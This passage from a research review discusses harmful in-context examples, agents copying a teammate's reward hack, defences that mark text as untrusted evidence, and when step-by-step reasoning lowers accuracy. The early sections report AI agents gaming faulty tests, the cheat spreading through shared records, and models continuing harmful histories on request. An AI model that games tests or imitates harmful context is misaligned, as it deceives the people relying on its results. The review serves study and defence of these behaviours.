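GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 outputs from each model per condition. A sample that small could easily miss an effect of a few percentage points, and there is a small chance it would miss even one close to Grok's. Open-weight Qwen and Mistral models also showed no consistent gap, even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

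Adding more examples also didn't make Gemini steadily worse, although the formula from Bigelow and colleagues implies that it would. Gemini gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time with two to eight financial examples, but only 7.8% of the time with 64. This may be because Gemini refused more often as the prompt grew. Bigelow and colleagues compared only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so they didn't account for refusals. The test of Gemini used only one collection of examples, so the fall may also be due to the particular examples added later.

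A model that resists bad examples may still follow them when explicitly asked to. In *History Anchors* (2026), models read a history of three harmful actions and then chose one of four actions. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never chose an unsafe action in 100 scenarios. When the researchers added one sentence asking them to stay consistent with the history, they chose unsafe actions 91% to 98% of the time. A developer could easily write a similar sentence to keep a product's tone uniform. This is weaker evidence about unrelated questions, though, because the choices continued the same scenario.

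Newer models seem more resistant to bad examples when nobody asks them to continue. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent models were much less likely than older ones to carry on from a history of misaligned actions. But they rarely pointed out that anything in the history was wrong, so a developer can't count on the model to report a bad example.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

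Bad examples can also come from other models. AI agents, which use tools and work through a task in many steps, often share a record of their work, and each entry acts as an example for the next agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on whether cheating spreads this way. Most used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, at medium reasoning effort.

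Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. An agent could honestly submit a correct solution anyway or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code to pass that test, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked in teams, a program added each agent's code to a shared record and labelled it "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

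When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat in the record, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

There are two plausible explanations. The label may work as permission, or the teammate's code may simply show how to pass an otherwise impossible test. Vaid found support for both:

- Among agents working alone, one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests was enough for 30 of 68 to cheat. Without that sentence or any cheat to copy, 4 of 68 team agents did. This supports permission, since nobody had shown them a method.
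- Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. The cheat was still there to copy, so the drop also points to permission.
- When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. A rejection gives no permission, so many of them were probably copying the method.

This is only partly the same mechanism as emergent misalignment. In both cases, a model continues behaviour from its context, especially when something suggests that the behaviour is welcome. But cheating helps an agent pass its current test, whereas reckless financial advice doesn't help a model answer someone who is lonely abroad.

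Vaid also tested agents only on programming problems. When agents received a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Cheating sometimes carried over to a similar task, but nobody tested whether it affected answers to unrelated questions.

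Notes can have a larger effect than this result implies. *The Memory Trap* (2026) found that notes from harmless sessions raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% on another set of problems with conflicting tests, while Claude Fable 5's rate barely changed. No one had shown the model an example of cheating, so copying can't explain the increase. One possible explanation is that the notes recorded a preference for getting on with the work without asking.

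It is hard to say which company's models resist copying best. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's trials with an accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats in up to 84.9% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. The two experiments used different cheats and model versions, so developers should test the exact model and setup they use.

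### Marking text as evidence

If harmful text does damage mainly because the model treats it as behaviour to continue, a developer can try telling the model to treat it as something else. Liu and colleagues tried this with a system message that marked a block of text as untrusted evidence. They tested it on Gemini against user messages that told the model to imitate the harmful answers. Some of these messages also included false claims of authority. The prompts in each pair differed only in the system message.

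Without the system message, 40% to 56% of the answers were misaligned. With it, none of the 105 answers in any of the four combinations of subject and attack were misaligned. The model could still use the marked text, and in a separate check it found a code hidden there in all 64 attempts.

In ordinary retrieval, presenting documents neutrally may be enough to keep unsafe answers rare. When Gemini received a mixture of safe and harmful documents as evidence, 1.0% of its answers to related questions about finance and 2.6% of those about sports were unsafe. When the prompt asked it to continue the documents' behaviour, the rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5%.

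Liu and colleagues tested the system message on one model against fixed attacks, and they don't present it as a general defence. An attacker who adapts to the message might still succeed. The message also changed two things at once, by describing the text as evidence and by giving that description priority over the user's request.

A weaker version of the idea had little effect on Vaid's agents. When a header stated that the shared record was for information only, GPT-4.1's cheating fell from 86% to 80%. The header was in the record rather than in a system message, which may be why it had less effect. Even with the header, the record also still showed the agents a way to pass the faulty test.

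Marking text as evidence suits retrieved documents, tool output and old conversations that the model should consult without copying. It doesn't help with the shop's own few-shot examples, because the shop wants the model to imitate them, so someone has to read those examples and delete the harmful ones.

When agents shared a record and an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test before the system had labelled the cheat, 20% of the others cheated. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, since agents can't copy code they never see, but Vaid leaves testing this to future work.

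## On which tasks step-by-step reasoning lowers accuracy

Asking a model to reason before it answers can lower its accuracy, even when the prompt contains good examples or none. Whether it does depends heavily on the task. In 2022 experiments by Kojima and colleagues, "Let's think step by step" greatly improved results on grade-school maths but lowered them on questions about everyday knowledge. Later work found a similar split.

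### Where the gains are

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched the papers of three 2024 conferences and found 110 that made a total of 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answering. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. Sprague and colleagues don't count this last gain in favour of chain of thought, because it uses more computation and a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount.

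They also ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain from step-by-step reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. But 59 of 182 comparisons on datasets of knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning also showed a significant gain. Nearly half of these were on MMLU and its harder successor, where maths questions again accounted for most of the gain.

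One study separated planning from execution to find out why reasoning helps with maths. The model first turned a word problem into a short program, then stated the result immediately, worked through the program step by step, or passed it to a Python interpreter. Stating the result immediately usually brought little of the benefit. Working through the steps brought much more, and the interpreter did best in most settings. So reasoning seems to help mainly by letting the model keep track of intermediate results.

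This explains why a task with nothing to calculate gains little from reasoning. It doesn't explain why some tasks get worse.

### Tasks where thinking aloud also hurts people

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for losses in an unusual way. They took six kinds of task on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words. They expected models to do worse too, but only where the cause of the human failure also applied to models. That left three tasks:

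- **Artificial grammars.** The model sees letter strings that follow hidden rules and judges whether a new string fits. In one comparison, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when it answered directly and 62.5% with chain of thought.
- **Faces.** The model has to find the same person among several faces. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97.8% to 94.8%. All six models did worse, five of them significantly.
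- **Labels with exceptions.** The model learns the labels of ten vehicles from feedback, over up to 15 rounds. One feature predicts the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour identifies it exactly. GPT-4o needed 2.9 rounds on average without reasoning and 12.5 with it.

With reasoning, GPT-4o stopped improving at about eight out of ten correct on the vehicles. The 80% rule alone would give the same accuracy, so the model was probably relying on that rule even though its prompt already contained all the correct labels.

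The parallel with people did not hold on the other three tasks. People get worse at spotting a contradiction after trying to explain it, but on one set of such problems reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9%, though Gemini 1.5 Pro, which started at 73.2%, lost five points. People judge the water level in a tilted cup better by imagining the movement than by describing it. Models have no experience of such movement, and reasoning made no significant difference to their accuracy. People also choose badly among apartments when they have too many details to remember, whereas a model has every detail in its prompt. Reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95% when one apartment was clearly the best.

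Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to change these tasks to run them on models, which may have removed the effect. Still, psychology helped them find tasks on which step-by-step reasoning lowers accuracy. Their 50 results contained significantly more and larger losses than 378 comparisons taken from Sprague and colleagues.

### Why reasoning can make an answer worse

Besides a lack of steps to exploit, two common explanations for the losses are that the model has learned a pattern it can't put into words and that a longer output gives it more chances to go wrong. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for both.

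Zheng and colleagues tested 16 models on nine datasets where the model must work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new input. Direct answering beat chain of thought by 5.1 points on average. The gap was largest on symbolic puzzles, which seems to contradict the meta-analysis, where symbolic tasks gained the most from chain of thought. The results probably differ because maths problems require the model to apply rules it already knows, while these puzzles require it to discover one. When the two abilities were tested separately on two datasets, models were worse at stating the right rule than at applying a rule given to them.

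In another experiment, models recited Shakespeare's sonnets or counted down from a number before answering. This separates the examples from the answer, as a chain of thought does, but without any reasoning that could contain errors. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer, so distance alone lowers accuracy. On two datasets, though, the recitations lowered accuracy less than real reasoning did, even when they were longer, so the content of the reasoning must also have lowered it.

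On one of the language tasks, models using chain of thought got 16.7% of the answers right, but they both stated the correct rule and applied it correctly only 5.3% of the time. Many of the right answers must therefore have followed a wrong explanation, which fits the idea that a model can use a pattern it can't describe.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a different problem, which is that reasoning can make a model apply too strict a standard. They asked 28 models whether a conclusion reasonably follows from a rule that allows exceptions. From "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", for example, it is reasonable to infer that Tweety flies, unless Tweety turns out to be a penguin. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model. These are some of the results:

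| Model | Direct answering | Change with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5% | −7.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0% | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 93.5% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 89.0% | +5.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.2% | +17.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78.1% | −41.5 |

The 18 models that scored above 75% without reasoning lost 11.1 points on average. Part of this drop comes from selecting models that already did well, since a model at 96% can gain at most 4 points but can lose many more. The other ten models gained 9.2 points on average, mostly because two of them had started far below chance.

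Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong answers of three models. In some, the model treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly". In others, it rejected a reasonable conclusion because the conclusion didn't follow with certainty. A model can reason coherently in this way and still answer a stricter question than the one in the prompt.

### Medical records and exam questions

Most of these tasks are puzzles, but step-by-step reasoning can also lower accuracy on practical tasks. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks with real clinical text in nine languages, such as extracting information from patient records. When the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis, 82 of the 95 models did worse. GPT-4o's average score fell from 44.2 to 40.7. Stronger models generally lost less, with the top fifth losing 5.8% of their score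 and the bottom fifth 9.9%.

The losses were larger where the reasoning was longer. Hard cases tend to produce long reasoning, so Wu and colleagues compared each group of answers with direct answers to the same questions. For GPT-4o, the loss still grew from roughly 5 points with the shortest reasoning to 15 with the longest. This is consistent with longer reasoning introducing more errors, although a model may also write more because it is already handling the question badly. Some of the loss could also come from formatting errors, since many of the tasks required an exact output format.

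Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, gave 4,183 medical exam questions to MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google. Chain of thought lowered its accuracy from 47.6% to 41.9%, changing 750 answers from right to wrong and 512 from wrong to right.

The test setup may have caused some of the 750 cases. It stopped each output after 256 tokens, and the scoring program took the first valid answer letter it found. In the paper's main example, which asked about white patches in a baby's mouth, the model correctly answered D, a yeast infection, without reasoning. With reasoning, it went through the options, called A (tuberculosis) rare in children, and ran out of tokens while discussing B. The program scored this as A. Sadanandan and Behzadan note that the program failed to find an answer in only 2.1% of the outputs with reasoning, but a program that accepts the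 first letter it finds will rarely report a failure.

Other errors look like real mistakes. In a case of poisoning with organophosphates (chemicals used in pesticides), the model identified the poison and the right antidote, but then continued reasoning and chose a drug that would make the patient worse.

Adding three example questions to the prompt lowered MedGemma's accuracy more than chain of thought did, from 47.6% to 35.7%. With the examples, the model chose option A 76% of the time, although A was correct for only 32% of questions. It already chose A 46% of the time without examples, so the examples seem to have strengthened an existing bias. Chain of thought lowered accuracy without the examples but raised it to 40.8% with them, so it is worth testing examples and reasoning together.

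### Stereotyped and harmful answers

In 2022, Shaikh and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts made models more likely to give stereotyped and harmful answers. More recent evidence suggests that reasoning doesn't have this effect in general.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, had models pair words with social groups. A model might have to attach "Ben" or "Julia" to each word in a list about careers and families. If it gives every career word to Ben and every family word to Julia, it scores 1. A balanced answer scores 0, and reversing the stereotype scores −1. These are the averages over 15 stereotypes:

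| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (prompted to reason) | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Turning on thinking removed most of the measured bias in Claude but made no significant difference in Gemini. OpenAI's o3 also scored much lower on bias than GPT-4.1, but they are different models, so the gap may not be due to reasoning alone. Reasoning did not reduce the models' associations with words unrelated to social groups, so it probably doesn't weaken associations in general. A company's safety training may determine how reasoning affects its model's bias.

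Apsel and Jones measured only indirect associations, and they cite earlier work in which reasoning amplified bias on more explicit tests. They didn't test whether reasoning makes a model more likely to help with a harmful request.

### Comparing the same model with thinking on and off

Nearly all the losses above come from asking ordinary models to reason. The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report for a reasoning model, 36.3 points on the artificial grammars, comes from comparing OpenAI's o1-preview with GPT-4o. Those models differ in more than whether they reason, so a better test uses one model and changes only the thinking setting.

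The clinical tests included eight Qwen3 models with thinking both on and off. These are the average scores for four of them:

| Model | Off, direct prompt | Off, step-by-step prompt | On, direct prompt | On, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |

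With the direct prompt, built-in reasoning raised all eight models' scores on clinical text by about 2 to 6 points. Adding a request for step-by-step analysis then lowered the scores of seven of them. The paper's title is therefore too broad for these models, because their built-in reasoning helped and the harm came from asking for a second, visible analysis.

*BrainBench* (2026), which tests common sense, reports that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent but hurt on some trick questions and on everyday physics, where the first answer was sometimes right. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model with tools did worse with thinking on. In one, it did a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, but with thinking off it used the code tool and got it right. In another, it concluded that an online document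 was inaccessible without trying to open it. These cases don't show how often thinking causes such errors.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) sets out a stricter test of how thinking affects the way models read "some" and "or". People usually take "some guests left" to mean that not all of them did. The paper hypothesizes that thinking makes models drop this everyday inference but helps them with meanings that depend more on the situation. If a loss appears only when the thinking budget is capped, the paper attributes it to truncation, a control that the MedGemma test needed.

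The general claim that reasoning hurts outside maths and logic therefore doesn't hold for reasoning models, though they still lose accuracy on particular tasks. None of these comparisons with thinking on and off includes the artificial grammar, face or vehicle tasks, so it is unclear whether the largest losses of 2024 would still appear in a current frontier model.

### Choosing between reasoning and direct answering

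A developer should start with reasoning when the answer depends on several steps that the model knows how to do, such as a calculation, a piece of code or a written policy with several conditions. If a tool can do the calculation, the model should use it. Direct answering is a better starting point when the task is to recognise something at a glance or continue a pattern from examples.

The shop's basic task, spotting refund requests, has few steps, so direct answering may be enough. But the shop also has a private rule that double charges count as "other". If the rule appears only in the examples, the model has to discover it, and reasoning did badly on that kind of task. The developer should write the rule in the prompt so that the model only has to apply it.

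The Qwen3 results support OpenAI's advice not to ask reasoning models to think step by step. A developer who can't turn a model's thinking off can compare its lowest reasoning effort with the default. For multiple-choice questions, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models often worked backwards from the options to justify one. Having the model reason first and then match its conclusion to the options reduced the problem.

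The shop should test the model with and without reasoning on the same labelled messages before choosing, with an output limit high enough for the model to finish its reasoning. If reasoning corrects only slightly more answers than it makes wrong, the difference may be due to chance, and the shop should test more messages or keep direct answering, which costs less and is faster.

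## How early mistakes spread and reasoning runs past a right answer

On clinical text, GPT-4o lost the most accuracy where its reasoning was longest. This may be because a mistake in an early step carries through to the answer, or because the model reaches the right answer and then changes it as it continues reasoning.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose the shop has a model calculate a refund in 20 steps, such as looking up prices and applying discounts, and each step has a 98% chance of being right. If the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the total, the chance that all 20 succeed is

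$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

A model that is almost always right at each step would still get about one refund in three wrong.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around. If p is the accuracy per step, the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s is

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of 50%, this gives a task length of about 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the length of the tasks a model can finish at that success rate, though it is only a small gain on a benchmark of short questions.

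The formula leaves out self-correction. If the model misreads a price at step 5 and fixes it at step 9, the refund is still right, so the true success rate can be higher than 67%. The formula also assumes that every step is equally reliable, whatever happened before it.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that steps become less reliable as a trace gets longer. In their main test, a model has to put a list into a given order by swapping neighbouring items. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 swaps but only 34% of those that needed 30. Their fitted formula starts with an error rate of about 2% and adds 0.1 percentage points with each step. At those rates, a model would get 20 steps in a row right about 54% of the time, compared with 67% if the error rate stayed at 2%. They fitted the formula to overall accuracy rather than measuring the error rate at each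 step, so other patterns of error might fit too.

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, found almost no decline on another task. They gave 16 open models chains of up to 128 rules of the form "if A, then B", and most models stayed close to 100%. If each step had been 98% accurate, only about 8% of the longest chains would have succeeded. But the right answer was always "True", so a model could score 100% without following the chain. When they added a premise that contradicted the chain and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct, the models without reasoning training scored close to zero, as one would expect if they answered "True" by default.

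The damage from a mistake also depends on what later steps do with it. In *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the example of 7 × 26, which a model can split into 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. If the model gets 15 in the first step and does the rest correctly, it ends up with 192, so an error of 1 becomes an error of 10. They prove that errors can stay bounded, grow linearly or grow exponentially with the number of steps, depending on how strongly each step reacts to a wrong input.

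### Sticking with a first answer

Mistakes at the start of a trace seem to be especially harmful. In one experiment from *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), researchers slightly altered a correct conclusion to make it wrong and inserted it as the first step of a model's reasoning. They then added the word "Alternatively" as a cue to reconsider, but accuracy was still much lower than after a correct first step.

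A model may even lean towards a wrong answer before it writes anything. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They estimated a model's "belief" from the probability it gave each option when answering directly, and treated low entropy, with most of the probability on one option, as a strong belief.

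The detailed analysis, mostly of Mistral-7B on everyday-knowledge questions, separated chain of thought into two stages: generating a trace from the question, p(z | x), and choosing an answer from the question and trace, p(y | x, z). In the first stage, when the model's belief was strong, its traces tended to be shorter, explain the preferred option and give fewer reasons against the others. The traces also usually supported the answer the model would have given directly. In the second stage, the model sometimes chose a different answer from the one its trace supported, mainly when its belief was weak. When the model was confidently wrong, most errors came from the first stage.

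If missing knowledge makes the bias worse, giving the model the relevant facts should help it benefit from reasoning. On one set of questions, supplying those facts roughly doubled the gain from chain of thought for two of the three models but slightly reduced it for the third.

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, found that wrong answers persist in newer models too. They had Qwen3-8B answer questions directly, then answer the same questions with full reasoning. Among questions it first got wrong, it gave the same wrong answer after reasoning on 26% in MMLU-Pro (the harder successor to MMLU) and 62% in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. For an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the figures were 32% and 59%.

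Neither experiment proves that the first answer causes the second. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge can give the same wrong answer twice without being biased by its first attempt. With only a few options, it will sometimes repeat a wrong answer by chance. In both cases, though, asking the model to think again may not help.

### When a model's errors lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models make more mistakes after seeing their own, using a task that needs no planning. The prompt listed common words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models handled the first turn almost perfectly, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

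The researchers then edited the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals were wrong. They counted a new turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of wrong totals rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 turns with a clean history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors.

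Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is an unwanted effect of in-context learning. The earlier answers act as examples, and if many of them are wrong, the model continues the pattern.

This doesn't change the 67% calculation, because a run without self-correction fails at its first error. It matters more when each answer counts separately. If the shop labels 100 messages in one long conversation, a few early mistakes could make the later labels worse. Starting a new conversation for each message avoids this. In the experiment, removing the earlier turns also reduced the effect, but telling models to check their answers did not eliminate it.

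Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trains them to solve the task instead of continuing the text, or because the chat history leaves out their earlier reasoning, so they approach each turn afresh. The experiment placed errors only in earlier answers, so it doesn't show that reasoning models are equally resistant to errors in the trace they are writing.

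### Measuring overthinking

A reasoning model can also reach the right answer without any early mistake and then keep reasoning. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens by interrupting reasoning traces at many points and asking for an answer at each one.

They began with a complete trace and split it at blank lines into steps of about 256 tokens. At the end of each step, they cut off the rest, inserted the marker that ends the model's thinking and generated 16 answers. The share of correct answers after k steps is P(k), where P(0) is the accuracy without any thinking and P(n) is the accuracy after the full trace. If L(k) is the number of thinking tokens up to that point and k* is the earliest point with the highest accuracy, the two measures are:

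$$\text{overthinking ratio} = 1 - \frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)}$$

$$\text{accuracy degradation} = P(k^*) - P(n)$$

For example, suppose accuracy on an 8,000-token trace peaks at 14 of 16 answers correct after 3,000 tokens, then falls to 12 of 16 by the end. The overthinking ratio is 62.5%, because 5,000 of the 8,000 tokens came after the peak. The accuracy degradation is 87.5% − 75% = 12.5 percentage points.

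Guan and colleagues collected traces from six open models released in 2025, 16 for each of 963 questions. The questions came from AIME, MATH500, GPQA and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 41.1% | 7.68 points | 4,963 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.5% | 9.07 points | 10,970 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 74.4% | 5.64 points | 10,031 |
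| R1-distilled 7B | 66.7% | 13.40 points | 8,548 |
| R1-distilled 14B | 64.8% | 9.50 points | 7,576 |
| R1-distilled 32B | 68.6% | 8.88 points | 7,598 |

Wasting more tokens doesn't necessarily mean losing more accuracy. On MATH500, 78.8% of the thinking came after accuracy peaked but lowered it by only 1.83 points, while on GPQA, 61.4% came after the peak and lowered accuracy by 16.98 points. Most late steps changed nothing, but among those that changed something, the share that lowered accuracy generally grew as the trace went on.

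Both measures are probably too high, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. Suppose accuracy stays at exactly 75% throughout a trace. With 16 answers at each of 30 points, there is an 86% chance that at least one point will have 15 or 16 correct answers, which would look like a later loss of about 19 percentage points. The effect is smaller in traces where the model nearly always gives the same answer. When Guan and colleagues used only four answers per point, the average overthinking ratio rose from 64.3% to 74.7% and the average degradation from 9.03 to 11.07 points. Using more than 16 answers would probably lower both.

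Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, separate verbose overthinking, where the model keeps its right answer but goes on writing, from harmful overthinking, where it ends with a wrong one. They also cut traces at many points. The last column below counts a question as correct if the model had the right answer at any point:

| Model and benchmark | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Right at any point |
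|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

The gap between the last two columns is the rate of harmful overthinking, about 20% to 33%. The GPQA figures probably include many lucky guesses, since a model that switches between four options for more than a hundred steps is likely to pick the right one at some point. Lucky guesses can't account for much of the gap on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

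The researchers also had a language model classify 4,842 harmful traces from models that process images. Most of the errors came from faulty logic or misreading the image, and few from arithmetic. In one trace, a model had to name an animal whose numbers would fall if gulls disappeared. It correctly chose krill, then switched to herring, even though its own explanation implied herring would increase.

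### Tasks where a larger budget lowers accuracy

Cutting a finished reasoning trace short shows where the model had the right answer, but not what would happen if a developer asked for more or less thinking. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models different thinking budgets.

In one task, models had to count the fruits in a prompt that mentioned an apple and an orange along with irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 got nearly 100% right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85% to 90% with long reasoning. When the distractions were snippets of Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. In its reasoning traces, the model tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable when the distractions were about probability, and improved with more reasoning when they were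 Python code.

Models also did badly when an easy question resembled a famous puzzle. One prompt gave the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one, but models often tried to solve the birthday paradox instead.

In a third task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study time, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Adding 8 or 16 examples to the prompt largely corrected this weighting.

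Gema and colleagues also ranked five answers to the same question by length, without setting a reasoning budget. When the fruit question had five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on the shortest answers to 30% on the longest. As with the clinical text, this doesn't establish that length caused the errors, and R1's accuracy didn't drop this way when the researchers set its budget directly.

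The researchers designed these tasks to expose failures. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, the same models stayed accurate as they reasoned longer. The models all date from 2025, so current frontier models may behave differently.

### What thinking adds and what it costs

A developer who switched off thinking to avoid these losses would usually lose far more accuracy on hard tasks. These are Guan and colleagues' averages for the six models:

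| Benchmark | No thinking | Full thinking | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 13.1% | 67.2% | 13,121 |
| MATH500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 3,678 |
| GPQA | 37.0% | 63.2% | 5,668 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.8% | 62.1% | 10,659 |

Across the four benchmarks, full thinking raised accuracy from about 36% to 72%. Compared with that, a loss of about nine points after the peak is modest. (The comparison is somewhat unfair to direct answering, because a model trained to think first may answer unusually badly when it can't.)

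Thinking also helps with long calculations. When Sinha and colleagues put many words into a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers without written reasoning, while the reasoning model R1 could add more than 100. Among 2025 frontier models, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result implies about 99.99% accuracy per step.

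The six models generated an average of 8,281 thinking tokens per question. At 100 tokens per second, a customer would wait about 83 seconds for an answer. If 64% of the tokens came after the peak, about 53 of those seconds would add nothing.

### Stopping earlier

Guan and colleagues calculated how many tokens a method could save if it always stopped reasoning at the best point. Choosing only between no thinking and full thinking for each question would match the accuracy of full thinking with 71.4% of the tokens. Choosing a token limit for each question would take 35.0%, and choosing a stopping point for each trace would take only 14.2%. Choosing for each trace could also raise accuracy to about 81%.

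These figures are upper limits, because the calculation uses the correct answers. They also partly reflect the luck described above. The best stopping point also varies a lot. Two traces from the same model for the same question differed in overthinking ratio by an average of 20 points.

In practice, stopping methods must rely on signals such as confidence. Shen and Yao tested two such methods on Qwen3-4B across seven benchmarks. DEER stops when the model seems confident enough in an intermediate answer. It used 13% fewer tokens than full reasoning, but average accuracy fell from 70.8% to 67.8%. Dynasor repeatedly asks for an answer and stops when the answer no longer changes, which can use more tokens than stopping early saves. It reached 69.3% accuracy but used 52% more tokens, counting input as well as output.

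Results also differed by task. On a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, DEER used 29% of the tokens and lost 1.5 points. On GPQA, it gained five points but used 60% more tokens.

A stable answer isn't necessarily right either. Caldarella and colleagues stopped traces once the answer had stayed the same for five steps. This roughly halved trace length but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. They also report that harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, but that increase is hard to interpret. Accuracy plus the harmful overthinking rate equals the share of questions the model got right at some point, and cutting a trace short can't increase that share. But the sum rose from 76.6% to 82.7%, so the figures probably don't all come from the same traces or the same calculation.

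Most developers will find it easier to change the reasoning effort. The shop can compare effort levels on its labelled messages and choose one for each task. A disputed bill with several discounts probably needs more effort than a refund request, so using one level for both would waste tokens on the requests or reduce accuracy on the bills.

### Checking steps and handing calculations to tools

Another option is to look for the mistake. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) uses a prompt to have a model find the earliest step responsible for an error and return the step, the step number and a reason. The earliest step matters because later ones may be correct calculations based on a wrong figure. The shop could then keep the steps before the error and have the model redo the rest.

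Models are poor at checking their own work. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave 14 open models that had not been trained to reason the same errors in two places: in the user's message, and at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continued. For instance, a model would correct a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but leave the same mistake uncorrected in its own answer.

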